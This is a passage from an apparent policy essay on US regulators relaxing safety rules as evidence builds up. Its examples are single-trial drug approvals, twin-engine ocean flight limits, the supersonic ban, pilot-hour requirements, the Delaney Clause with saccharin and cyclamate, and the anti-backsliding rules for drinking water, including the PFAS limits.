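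Experience made this loosening defensible, but the priorities of the FDA's new leaders best explain its timing. The agency credits advances in biology and better data, and it had decades of approvals based on one trial to draw on. However, Prasad and Makary cite successes such as imatinib without comparing the later results of drugs approved on one trial with those of drugs approved on two. That comparison would be the most relevant evidence, and the FDA notice does not include it either. The notice does invite comments on cost savings under Executive Order 14192, Trump's 2025 order to cut regulation. The agency was also treating vaccines more strictly in the same period. It had refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, and reversed that decision only the day before it announced the one-trial default.

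Those leaders have since left. Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, report that Makary resigned in May and that his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December. Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner. According to the headline of RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, Diamantas had backtracked on policies that Makary issued through journal articles. But the push for flexibility continued, and in October the FDA announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases (Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

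Comments on the one-trial guidance closed on 22 September, and the guidance appears to have still been a draft in early December. The FDA labels it non-binding and "not for implementation", although on 3 December Clinical Supply Leader still described one trial as the agency's default practice. The 1997 law allows the FDA to accept a single trial but does not require it to, so a later commissioner could go back to requiring two trials without asking Congress.

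## Aviation: twin-engine ocean flights and the ban on supersonic flight over land

Airliners crash too rarely for regulators to test a safety rule with anything like a drug trial, but engines sometimes stop in flight without causing an accident, and airlines report each shutdown. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, used these reports to relax a limit on twin-engine airliners step by step from 1985. The FAA also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and did not propose lifting the ban until 2026.

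### Sixty minutes from an airport

In 1953 American regulators barred airliners with two or three engines from any route that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine out. Piston engines failed often, but jet engines were far more reliable. Regulators exempted three-engine airliners in 1964 but held twins to the limit for another two decades, which kept twins off many direct ocean routes.

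Flights that the limit did not prevent produced evidence against it. Twin-engine planes flew long hours over land, and an engine shutdown there is as informative as one over the sea. Many other countries followed a looser international guideline of 90 minutes, and in the 1970s airlines flew the twin-engine Airbus A300 over parts of the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Airlines wanted to save the fuel that extra engines burn, and Boeing, whose twin-engine 767 entered service in 1982, pressed the FAA to go further. Lynn Helms, then head of the FAA, reportedly told a Boeing executive that it would be a cold day in hell before twins flew long routes over water.

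The FAA loosened its rule in 1985 and let airlines apply to fly twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from an airport. These flights are called extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988, and since 2007 it has allowed longer diversions for aircraft designed and approved for them. The Boeing 777 received approval for 330 minutes in 2011. Each time, the FAA also required more reliable engines, measured by the shutdown rate across the world's fleet of that type.

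| From | Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine independently stops during the diversion | Expected double stoppages per billion flight-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 6 in 100,000 | 2.4 |
| 2007 | Over 180 minutes (330 in this example) | 0.01 | 5.5 in 100,000 | 1.1 |

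The last two columns are calculated from the shutdown rate per engine-hour, *r*, and the length of the diversion in hours, *t*. Once one engine has stopped, the chance that the other stops before landing is about *r* × *t*. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and a three-hour diversion, that is 0.00002 × 3, or 6 in 100,000. Either engine can stop first, so first stoppages occur at a rate of 2*r* per hour of flight, and double stoppages at about 2*r*²*t*. This estimate overstates the risk, because an aircraft spends most of its flight closer to an airport than the limit allows.

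The risk of losing both engines rises with the square of the shutdown rate but only in direct proportion to the time flown on one engine, so halving the rate more than makes up for doubling the time. Between 1985 and 2007 the FAA nearly tripled the time a twin-engine plane could spend on one engine, yet the calculated risk of losing both fell by almost 90%. The rule had loosened in that it let airlines do much more than before, but the level of safety it required had risen.

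The FAA also relaxed the evidence it required. At first, an aircraft type needed a record in ordinary service before it could fly far from land. For the Boeing 777, the FAA accepted extensive ground and flight tests instead, and in 1995 it approved the aircraft for 180 minutes before airlines had carried any passengers on it.

### When both engines stop for the same reason

The arithmetic assumes that engines fail independently, which is the weakest part of the argument. In May 1983 a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet left Miami for the Bahamas. Mechanics had fitted oil-system parts to all three engines without the rubber seals, and the oil leaked out. The crew shut down one engine as a precaution, and then the other two stopped. The crew restarted the first engine and landed safely. If three engines that each stop 0.02 times per 1,000 hours failed independently, the chance of all three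 stopping in the same hour would be less than one in 100 trillion.

The maintenance rules for extended operations are meant to keep one mistake from affecting both engines. An airline must avoid assigning the same mechanic to do the same work on both engines during one visit. If it cannot, a second qualified person must supervise the work, and the airline must verify afterwards that it was done properly. Mechanics also inspect the aircraft before an extended flight and track how much oil each engine uses, since an increase can reveal a fault before the engine stops.

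These precautions cannot remove every common cause of both engines failing. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic when a fuel line cracked, because mechanics had installed a mismatched part while replacing an engine. The crew did not recognise the leak and fed fuel to it from the undamaged side. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft glided to the Azores. All 306 people on board survived. Using separate mechanics for each engine would not have helped, because one faulty installation and one mistaken procedure were enough to drain the fuel for both engines.

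A diversion can itself put the remaining engine at risk. In 2018 engineers found that compressor blades in some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787 could crack if the engine ran at high power for a long time, as it must when the other has stopped. Only a few years before, the FAA had approved diversions of up to 330 minutes for those aircraft. It cut the limit to 140 minutes because of the new evidence, without waiting for a crash.

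An aircraft can also need an airport quickly because of a fire in the hold or a loss of cabin pressure, however many engines it has. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) proposed applying some of the requirements for twins to aircraft with more engines. The final rule, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), covered long flights by passenger aircraft with two or more engines but exempted cargo aircraft with more than two from most of its requirements. The rule let twins fly further and also tightened the requirements for some of their larger competitors.

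Since 1985, no twin-engine airliner appears to have crashed because its second engine failed from an unrelated cause during an extended diversion. The system has been tested in practice, including in 2003, when a United Airlines 777 flew for about three hours on one engine over the Pacific before landing in Hawaii. But the calculation predicts only one to ten double failures in a billion hours, so a clean record would be likely even if the true risk were several times higher. The shutdown rate, which regulators can measure every year, is stronger evidence.

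The limit on twin-engine ocean flights is one of the clearest cases of a rule being loosened because of evidence. Manufacturers and airlines wanted the change and supplied much of the data, but engine shutdowns are hard to hide or reinterpret, and the FAA set the thresholds the data had to meet. The first extension for twins came 32 years after the original rule, and the second came three years later. McCray and colleagues classify air safety as planned adaptation, along with the FDA's drug monitoring.

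### A speed limit in place of a noise limit

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a loud crack called a sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA had jets fly supersonic over Oklahoma City up to eight times a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the booms. Britain and France were then developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1, the local speed of sound, over the United States.

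Sonic booms were a real harm, so the ban was not a false positive, but its flaw was that it restricted speed instead of noise. The FAA's 2026 proposal to replace the ban, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, explains that the agency did this because researchers in 1973 could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, and the technology to monitor and control booms was limited. Even then, the FAA said that it did not object to speed itself and that aircraft might one day fly supersonic without a boom reaching the ground.

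The speed ban made a supersonic aircraft that nobody could hear as unlawful as Concorde. Under a noise limit, a company can design an aircraft to meet the limit, measure its noise over a desert and sell it. The FAA offered special permits, but only for research and testing by an individual aircraft in a limited area. A company could use a permit to show that its aircraft was quiet, but not that people would tolerate it in regular service, and a successful test gave the company no right to carry passengers. The FAA lacked the data on public tolerance that it needed to set a noise limit.

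The FAA had an alternative to banning supersonic flight over land as early as 1978. That year it dealt with booms that reached the coast from aircraft still out at sea by restricting the booms themselves. Aircraft flying to and from American airports could still fly supersonic offshore if their crews had flight limits that kept booms from reaching American soil. The agency could have set the same condition for flights over land, though few aircraft of the time could have met it.

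The ban on supersonic flight over land outlasted several attempts to prepare for new aircraft. The FAA asked for information on supersonic noise in 1986 and proposed take-off and landing limits in 1990, but withdrew them in 1994 because it said it needed more research. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead in setting supersonic standards. The FAA proposed new take-off and landing limits in 2020, then turned to negotiations at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel. In 2021 it simplified applications for test permits. The criteria for those permits had dated from the 1970s, according to the FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* (2019).

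Supersonic flight also faced a fuel problem. Concorde burned so much that airlines struggled to make money from it even over the ocean, where it flew freely until 2003. And because the ban applied only to civil flights, government aircraft could have collected the missing data on public tolerance much sooner. Still, a manufacturer deciding whether to spend billions on a quieter aircraft had no noise target, and no assurance that meeting one would open the large American market.

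### The order of June 2025

On 6 June 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14304, which directed the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and set an interim noise standard. The deadline for repeal was 3 December 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA missed that deadline and published only a proposal seven months later, on 2 July 2026.

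The proposal would allow civil supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the surface stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with roughly 2 for Concorde. An operator would have to show the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that it could meet the limit, and would then no longer need permission for individual flights or areas.

Aircraft can meet the limit by a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour in warm air near the ground, but only about 660 in the cold air where airliners cruise. A plane at Mach 1.1 at that height flies at about 726 miles an hour, which is faster than sound around the plane but slower than sound at the surface. As the shock waves descend into warmer air, they speed up and bend back towards the sky. Only a low rumble reaches the ground, and NASA compared it with background street noise. Wind and temperature change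 the safe speed from place to place, so the crew need good weather data and must adjust their speed as they fly.

NASA demonstrated the technique in test flights in 2012, and the company Boom Supersonic did so in February 2025 with a small test aircraft under one of the FAA's special permits. Some of the evidence against the ban therefore came from a flight allowed by the exception for testing, though NASA had gathered its evidence 13 years before the order. The other main source for the new limit was a 1980 government study of Concorde's sonic booms in New England.

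The limit is set at the point where Mach cutoff works. The FAA concedes that it lacks data on how much boom people would tolerate, so its proposal excludes aircraft that make a quiet boom instead of none. The agency estimates that the proposal would save about $2.4 million in permit applications, not counting any value from faster travel. It does not expect anyone to seek approval for a new aircraft type under this rule alone, because it has not yet set noise limits for take-off and landing.

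NASA built the X-59 research aircraft to test the quiet boom. Its shape, including a very long nose, keeps the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a soft thump. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that the aircraft first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached its target of Mach 1.4, or 924 miles an hour, at about 55,000 feet, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026). That is much too fast for Mach cutoff, so the aircraft relies entirely on its shape to soften the boom.

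The early flights tested how the aircraft handled and revealed little about its noise. A conventional jet accompanied the X-59 on each of its first 25 flights, up to 21 August, and NASA (2026) says that the accompanying jet's booms drowned out any noise the X-59 made. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reports that the X-59 had flown more than 40 times by the end of October. NASA planned to measure the thump next, then fly over communities and survey the people below. Those surveys could supply the evidence the FAA has lacked since 1973 on how much noise people will tolerate, but the order set a June 2027 deadline for a final noise standard, which leaves little time to use them. The international body does not expect to finish its standard for quiet booms until 2031.

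Congress has moved in the same direction. The House passed a bill on 24 March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight over land within a year, provided no boom reaches the ground, and a Senate committee approved its version in July, according to *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee* (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, 2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties. The comment period on the FAA's proposed rule closed on 17 August. As of early December, neither the rule nor the bill appears to have become final, so the 1973 ban still seems to be in force.

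As with the radiation rules, a presidential order explains the timing of the proposal, and evidence explains much of its content. The evidence for Mach cutoff is good, and the FAA declined to allow quiet booms before anyone had tested how people react to them. But the agency heard more from industry than from residents while preparing the proposal. It held eight listening sessions in August 2025, all with manufacturers and trade associations, although residents under the flight paths could also comment once the proposal was published.

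### Fifteen hundred hours

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The plane had slowed too much on its approach. When a warning signalled that the wings were about to lose lift, the captain pulled back on the controls instead of lowering the nose. Investigators also raised concerns about the pilots' tiredness and training.

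Congress responded in 2010 with a law that required airline co-pilots to hold the same licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots had previously needed about 250. The FAA put the requirement into effect in 2013 and, as the law allowed, reduced the hours for some kinds of training. Former military pilots need 750 hours, and graduates of approved university aviation courses need 1,000.

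The accident itself gives the requirement little support, because the captain had more than 3,300 hours and the co-pilot more than 2,200, enough for both to qualify. Supporters, led by the largest pilots' union and the victims' families, point out that no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person between that crash and January 2025. They also argue that time in command of any aircraft teaches judgement, and that nobody should experiment with a system that works.

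This impressive record does not prove that the 1,500-hour requirement prevented crashes. In the same period, regulators introduced new limits on pilots' working hours and better training in recovering from a stall, the loss of lift that brought down the Colgan flight. Airline accidents had also been falling for decades. If inexperienced co-pilots caused one fatal crash every 20 years on average without the requirement, there would still be about a 45% chance of no such crash in 16 years. The FAA assessed the requirement before adopting it and could not find a measurable link between the 1,500-hour figure and accidents.

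Regional airlines, which hire most new pilots, say the requirement has left them short of crews and forced them to cut flights to small cities. They also say many pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners or towing banners in good weather, which does little to prepare them to fly an airliner through ice at night. University researchers examined the training records of 2,156 pilots whom regional airlines hired between 2005 and 2009. Those who arrived with 500 to 1,000 hours did at least as well in training as those with more. But training records don't show how safely pilots fly in service, and airlines may have hired only the most promising low-hour candidates. Aviation colleges also have an interest in shorter routes to becoming an airline pilot.

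European airlines put co-pilots with roughly 200 hours in large jets after intensive training, and their safety record is also very good, so 1,500 hours is probably not necessary for safe flying. The European record is weaker evidence about what would happen if American airlines dropped the requirement, because European cadets follow a structured programme that few American pilots go through.

Even so, attempts to relax the requirement have failed. In 2022 Republic Airways, a regional carrier, asked to hire graduates of its own academy at 750 hours, the minimum for military-trained pilots, and the FAA refused. In 2023 a House committee proposed letting pilots count more simulator time towards the total, but the full House removed the provision, and Congress's 2024 aviation law did not change the requirement. Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic when it made its request, became head of the FAA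 in July 2025. The requirement appears to have stayed in place under him, at least until December 2026.

Congress wrote the 1,500-hour requirement into law, which limits what the FAA can change by itself. Lee expected the beneficiaries of a rule to defend it when they are few and organised. Here they include pilots, whose pay rose sharply as recruits became scarce, and bereaved families who have lobbied Congress since 2009. Any legislator who votes for fewer hours risks blame for the next crash, whatever its cause. Twin-engine airliners could prove their reliability on short routes before the FAA let them fly long ones. Republic's academy would have offered a similar trial of pilots with fewer hours, but the FAA refused it and so did not get the data.

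## Chemicals: saccharin, the Delaney Clause and laws against weakening

Some American laws on chemicals restrict regulators even more than the 1,500-hour requirement for co-pilots does. A 1958 law requires the FDA to ban some food additives however small the risk, and a 1996 law forbids the EPA from weakening its limits on contaminants in drinking water. Under laws like these, an agency may be unable to loosen a rule even when it wants to and the evidence supports doing so.

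### A ban at any dose

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before selling it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York who had led hearings on chemicals in food, secured an extra condition, now called the Delaney Clause. It bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The clause applies regardless of dose, so an additive that gives rats tumours at enormous doses is unlawful in any quantity.

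The Delaney Clause was a reasonable precaution in 1958, when scientists knew of few carcinogens and had no reliable way to find a safe dose of one. Since then chemists have learned to detect far smaller traces, and many more substances have caused tumours in animals at high doses. Nuclear regulators also assume that no dose is safe, but they use the assumption to estimate how much harm a dose does and then permit some exposure, which the Delaney Clause does not allow.

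American courts have applied the Delaney Clause literally. In the 1980s the FDA approved a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, despite a similar clause for colourings. The agency had estimated that the lifetime risk of cancer was no more than 1 in 19 billion. If all five billion people then alive had used the dye, the expected number of cancers would have been about a quarter of one. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause had no exception for trivial risks.

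### The saccharin rats

Saccharin had been on sale for decades when studies in the early 1970s linked it to bladder tumours in rats. Canadian government scientists then fed rats a diet of 5% saccharin and raised their offspring on the same food. Of 45 male offspring, 12 developed bladder tumours, compared with none of 42 males whose parents had eaten ordinary food. A person would have had to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the dose.

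Toxicologists use such doses because small experiments miss small risks. Suppose a sweetener at ordinary doses gave cancer to one consumer in 1,000. Among 220 million Americans, that would be 220,000 cases, but an experiment on 50 rats with the same risk would have a 95% chance of finding none. A very high dose makes the effect easier to see, but it can also injure the animal in ways that a low dose never would.

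In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, as the Delaney Clause required. No other sugar substitute was on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. In April the agency offered to allow saccharin in tablets and powder but not in prepared foods, according to the history magazine American Heritage. Congress went further with the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which became law in November and barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin on the basis of existing studies. The act also commissioned new research and required a label stating that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". Congress kept extending the moratorium.

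The Act loosened the Delaney Clause for saccharin alone. Congress passed it because voters wanted the product, less than nine months after the FDA's announcement and before anyone had shown that the rat tumours were irrelevant to people. Congress later turned out to be right about saccharin.

### Why the tumours did not apply to people

Later research examined whether people who used saccharin got more bladder cancer and how saccharin caused tumours in rats. The National Toxicology Program, which compiles the federal list of carcinogens, reviewed the findings in *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens*.

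The human evidence was mostly reassuring. A 1975 study found no more bladder cancer among diabetics, who presumably used more sweeteners, than in the general population. A 1980 study of about 3,000 people with bladder cancer, by Robert Hoover and Patricia Strasser of the National Cancer Institute, found no overall association with sweeteners. Some small subgroups appeared to have a higher risk, and the National Toxicology Program could not exclude a slight risk for heavy users. Most of these studies also measured use of artificial sweeteners in general, not saccharin alone.

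The research on rats explained why the two species differed. Large amounts of sodium saccharin increase the volume and sodium content of a rat's urine. If the urine is also not acidic enough, crystals or other solids form and damage the bladder lining. The lining grows new cells to repair itself, and years of rapid growth give tumours more chances to start. Male rats are especially prone to this, perhaps because their urine contains a lot of protein. Human urine is different enough that the same sequence would not be expected in people.

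This mechanism also implies a threshold, since a dose too small to damage the bladder lining would not start the process. Rats developed the damage fairly consistently when saccharin made up 3% or more of their diet, and inconsistently below that. Saccharin does not bind to DNA, although a few tests found weak signs of genetic damage. The evidence for a safe dose is therefore much stronger for saccharin than for radiation, which can damage DNA directly.

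Some scientists were unconvinced. In 1997 the National Toxicology Program's advisory board voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the list, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an 'Anticipated' Carcinogen*. Michael Jacobson, who led a consumer group, argued in the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that animal studies had also found cancers in the lungs, ovaries and uterus. The programme considered the mouse studies, some of which had design flaws, too inconsistent to rely on. It concluded that it could not be certain saccharin was harmless, but no longer had good reason to expect cancer in people who used it as a sweetener.

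### Twenty years to remove a label

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The FDA withdraws its proposed ban |
| 1996 | Congress ends the warning notices in shops |
| May 2000 | The National Toxicology Program removes saccharin from its list |
| December 2000 | Congress ends the warning on packages |
| April 2001 | California removes saccharin from its list of carcinogens |
| December 2010 | The EPA stops classing saccharin as hazardous waste |

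The length of the delay depends on which evidence counts as decisive. The label remained for 20 years after Hoover and Strasser's study, and for nine after the FDA withdrew its proposed ban. But the case was not settled in 1980, because nobody could yet explain the rat tumours. The International Agency for Research on Cancer accepted the rat-specific explanation in 1999, according to OEHHA, California's office for assessing environmental health hazards. Federal law changed less than two years later. Food Engineering, a trade magazine, reported that President Clinton signed the repeal on 21 December 2000, about seven months after the federal delisting.

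The 1977 Act had provided a quicker route by letting the health secretary remove the label by regulation whenever "the current state of knowledge concerning saccharin" justified it. No secretary used that power in 23 years. The Act set no date for a decision, and an official who removed a cancer warning could expect criticism from people like Jacobson.

Much of the pressure to loosen the rules came from industry. The Calorie Control Council, a trade association, asked the National Toxicology Program to reconsider its listing of saccharin, and in 2003 a group of companies asked the EPA to reconsider its waste rules. The EPA agreed seven years later, according to KUNC (2010), a Colorado radio station. The loosening was still based on evidence, since public agencies examined the data and the human studies did not depend on the companies' account.

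Saccharin is one of the four false positives that Hansen and Tickner accepted. In a statement that the Los Angeles Times reported in 2000, Kenneth Olden, director of the institute that issued the federal list, called it "a prudent, protective step" to have treated saccharin as a likely human carcinogen after it caused tumours in rats. The mistake also did fairly little harm, because Congress had kept the product on sale. Under the FDA's original plan, Americans would have lost their only sugar substitute.

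### The ban on cyclamate

That is roughly what happened with cyclamate, a sweetener the FDA first approved in 1951. By the late 1960s it was common in diet drinks. Mazur and Jacobson recount in *Cyclamate* that in December 1968 the FDA lowered its recommended maximum intake to a level a 60-pound child could exceed by drinking two cans of diet soda. Meanwhile, one of the agency's scientists was finding deformities in chick embryos injected with cyclamate.

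In 1969 the manufacturer Abbott Laboratories reported bladder tumours in eight of 240 rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin. EBSCO's *Artificial Sweetener Cyclamate Is Introduced* compares the dose to 350 bottles of diet cola a day. A panel of six scientists urged a ban, and on 18 October the government announced that cyclamate would leave the market by February 1970. Saccharin stayed on sale, although the experiment could not show which sweetener had caused the tumours. Later experiments showed that saccharin alone could cause the same kind of tumour in rats.

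In 1973 Abbott asked the FDA to reverse the ban. The agency refused seven years later, saying the company had not proved that cyclamate did not cause cancer or inherited genetic damage. Abbott applied again in 1982. By 1985 the FDA's cancer committee had concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer. The National Academy of Sciences agreed that it probably does not cause cancer by itself, but thought it might strengthen the effect of other carcinogens.

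The ban nevertheless appears to remain in force in December 2026. American regulations treat food with any added or detectable cyclamate as adulterated, and FindLaw's *Cyclamate and its derivatives* showed the rule still in the federal code in January 2025. More than 50 countries allow the sweetener, according to *What is Sodium Cyclamate (E952) in food*, a page on an additives website. Canada allowed it in 1977 while preparing to ban saccharin, so for a time Canada and the United States disagreed about which sweetener was dangerous.

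Cyclamate is a less certain false positive than saccharin. In 2000, European regulators reduced the amount they considered safe because a substance the body makes from cyclamate had damaged the testes of laboratory animals. The European Union later lowered the limit in drinks from 400 to 250 milligrams per litre. BakeryandSnacks' *Sweeteners in food formulation face new rules* (2004) quotes a sweetener maker which said its new blends met the limit without extra cost or a change in taste. Because Europe had set a limit, it could respond to a new concern with a moderate cut, while the American ban still rests on an order from 1969.

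The best explanation for the difference between the two sweeteners is that saccharin was still on sale, while cyclamate's makers had to prove it safe before they could sell any. Saccharin's makers therefore had customers and a reason to pay for research. By the time the cancer evidence had turned in cyclamate's favour, aspartame was on the market, and a company that paid to overturn the ban would have had to share the benefit with every other manufacturer. Because the ban was national, experience abroad supplied some of the missing evidence, but no American company now seems to have enough to gain from using it.

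### The 1996 reform

The Delaney Clause caused its largest problem with pesticides. Under one section of the law, the EPA could weigh the risk of a pesticide residue on a raw apple against the benefit to farmers. If the residue became more concentrated when a factory made the apple into sauce, the law could treat it as a food additive, which made it subject to the Delaney Clause. A new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk might therefore be banned from processed food while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use on raw crops.

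In 1987 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, recommended a consistent standard of negligible risk. The EPA tried to adopt such a standard, tolerating cancer risks of up to about one in a million. A federal appeals court struck that policy down in 1992, again because the clause had no exception for small risks. The EPA then faced having to withdraw many pesticides it considered safe.

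Congress resolved the problem with the Food Quality Protection Act, which Clinton signed on 3 August 1996. The law exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's combined exposure through food, water and use at home. A pesticide that caused cancer only at high doses could now stay in use if people's actual exposure was low enough.

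The same law tightened the rules in other ways. It largely stopped the EPA from weighing health risks against benefits to farmers, and required it to add up the effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. It also normally required an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. Suppose the highest dose that does not harm rats is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The EPA would typically divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.1 milligrams. The extra margin for children reduces that to 0.01, unless good data show that a smaller margin is safe.

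The law gave the EPA ten years to reassess more than 9,000 existing residue limits under the new standard, and the agency revoked or changed thousands of them. In 2000 it reached an agreement with manufacturers to end nearly all household uses of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm the nervous system. The Delaney Clause dealt only with cancer, so it had never restricted chlorpyrifos for its effects on the nervous system.

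The reform came 38 years after the clause and nine years after the council's report. The evidence was good, but change became urgent only when a court ruling threatened farmers' pesticides. The bill also spared farmers and manufacturers an absolute ban and gave environmental groups the protections for children they wanted. The House passed it with no votes against.

The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives, and it has forced the FDA to withdraw approval for some that the agency does not believe endanger people. Ethyl acrylate, a synthetic flavouring, caused stomach tumours in rodents when researchers delivered high concentrations directly into the stomach, but not when the animals drank it in water or inhaled it. The National Toxicology Program removed it from the list of carcinogens in 2000, as it did saccharin. The FDA still withdrew approval for ethyl acrylate and five other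 flavourings in 2018, though it said that none of them endangered the public as used. In January 2025 it also withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3, which causes thyroid tumours in male rats by a process that does not occur in people. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye from food.

### A one-way rule for drinking water

Three days after easing the Delaney Clause, Clinton signed amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act that require the EPA to review each drinking-water regulation at least every six years. Any revision "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". Lawyers call this an anti-backsliding clause because it forbids replacing a standard with a less protective one. Similar clauses cover the energy efficiency of household appliances and many permits for discharging waste into rivers.

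The 1996 amendments let the EPA choose a looser limit when it first regulates a contaminant if the benefits of a strict one would not justify the cost. It cannot later weaken that limit because of cost. This gives the agency an incentive to be careful at the start, and perhaps to set a weaker limit than it would if it could loosen the limit later.

The EPA's radium limit shows how the clause works. The limit was 5 picocuries per litre, a measure of radioactivity, for two forms of radium combined. In 1991 the agency proposed to raise it to 20 for each form, but it had not adopted the change by 1996. In 2000 it kept the old limit, citing both the new clause and newer estimates that radium was more dangerous than it had thought. Waukesha, Wisconsin, whose wells exceeded the limit, was among those that sued, and they lost in 2003. The court accepted the EPA's view that a revision must preserve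 the protection that the existing limit "actually provides".

There are good reasons for such a clause. It guards against the erosion Wagner and colleagues described, in which small concessions to industry add up. Cancers caused by contaminated water can also take decades to appear, so a period without visible harm is poor evidence that a limit is unnecessary. And a city that borrows money for a treatment plant needs some confidence that the requirement will outlast the next election.

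The disadvantage is that the clause could also protect a mistakenly strict limit. If scientists discovered that a contaminant, like saccharin, harmed rats by a process that does not occur in people, the EPA could argue that raising the limit would still "maintain" protection. But the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges to these rules, wrote in 2023 that revisions "may increase but not decrease health protections". An agency that wanted to loosen a limit would have to prove that nobody would be worse off, which is much harder than showing that the risk is small.

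The same court had already applied a similar restriction to an earlier stage, the decision to regulate. The EPA decided in 2011 to regulate perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient that can interfere with the thyroid. In 2020 it reversed the decision, citing new scientific information. In 2023 the court ruled that the agency had no legal power to do so. Once the agency decides to regulate a contaminant, it must therefore set a limit, even if it later believes that the evidence has changed.

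### The attempt to withdraw the PFAS limits

The most important test of the anti-backsliding clause concerns PFAS, a family of fluorinated chemicals used in non-stick coatings, waterproof fabrics and firefighting foam. They are called "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on six of them in drinking water, with compliance due in 2029. In May 2025, under a new president, it announced that it would delay some of the limits and withdraw the others. It published formal proposals in May 2026.

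| Chemicals | Limit set in 2024 | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA and PFOS | 4 parts per trillion each | Keep the limits, but let eligible water systems apply for up to two more years |
| PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 parts per trillion each | Withdraw |
| Mixtures of two or more of PFHxS, PFNA, GenX and PFBS | Hazard index of 1 | Withdraw |

The hazard index covers chemicals that may do harm together even when each is below its own limit. The water supplier divides each chemical's measured concentration by a health-based level and adds the results. Water with 8 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 8 of GenX meets both individual limits, but its index is 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6, which rounds to 2 and exceeds the limit of 1.

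According to the EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions* (2026), the proposal rests entirely on a procedural mistake. The agency does not argue that these chemicals are safer than it thought. The law requires it to decide whether a contaminant needs regulating before it sets a limit. For PFOA and PFOS, it finished that step in 2021 and proposed limits in 2023. For the other chemicals, it proposed both the decision and the limits in March 2023 and made both final in April 2024. The EPA argued at the time that the law allowed this, but it now says that the public should have had two separate rounds of comment. It has declined to take comments on the health evidence.

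Even if the earlier procedure was unlawful, the agency still has to show that the anti-backsliding clause doesn't prohibit the withdrawal. It argues that the clause covers revisions of lawful rules, not the withdrawal of an unlawful one. It also argues that, even if the clause applies, nobody would lose protection, because no water system has yet had to meet the limits.

Chemical manufacturers support the first argument. In *EPA's Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War*, Rizzuto quotes them distinguishing between stopping an agency that has merely "reevaluated the facts" and binding it to a rule "that was invalid in the first place". This is a serious point because a court can cancel an unlawful limit without breaching the clause. But if an agency can reach the same result by declaring its own rule unlawful, each new administration will have a reason to look for errors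 in the rules it dislikes. Three environmental groups, Earthjustice, NRDC and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), strongly opposed the withdrawal in their comments.

The second argument is weaker. Drinking-water limits usually take effect several years after the EPA adopts them, to give suppliers time to install equipment. If the clause applied only once a limit took effect, a new government could cancel almost any limit its predecessor had recently set, and could first delay the effective date to give itself more time. The clause would then give the least protection to the newest rules, which are the most likely to be attacked.

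The perchlorate ruling stops the EPA from using new science to abandon a decision to regulate, so the agency insists that the PFAS proposal has nothing to do with science. A law meant to prevent careless weakening of rules has therefore given officials a reason to rely on procedure instead of examining the evidence.

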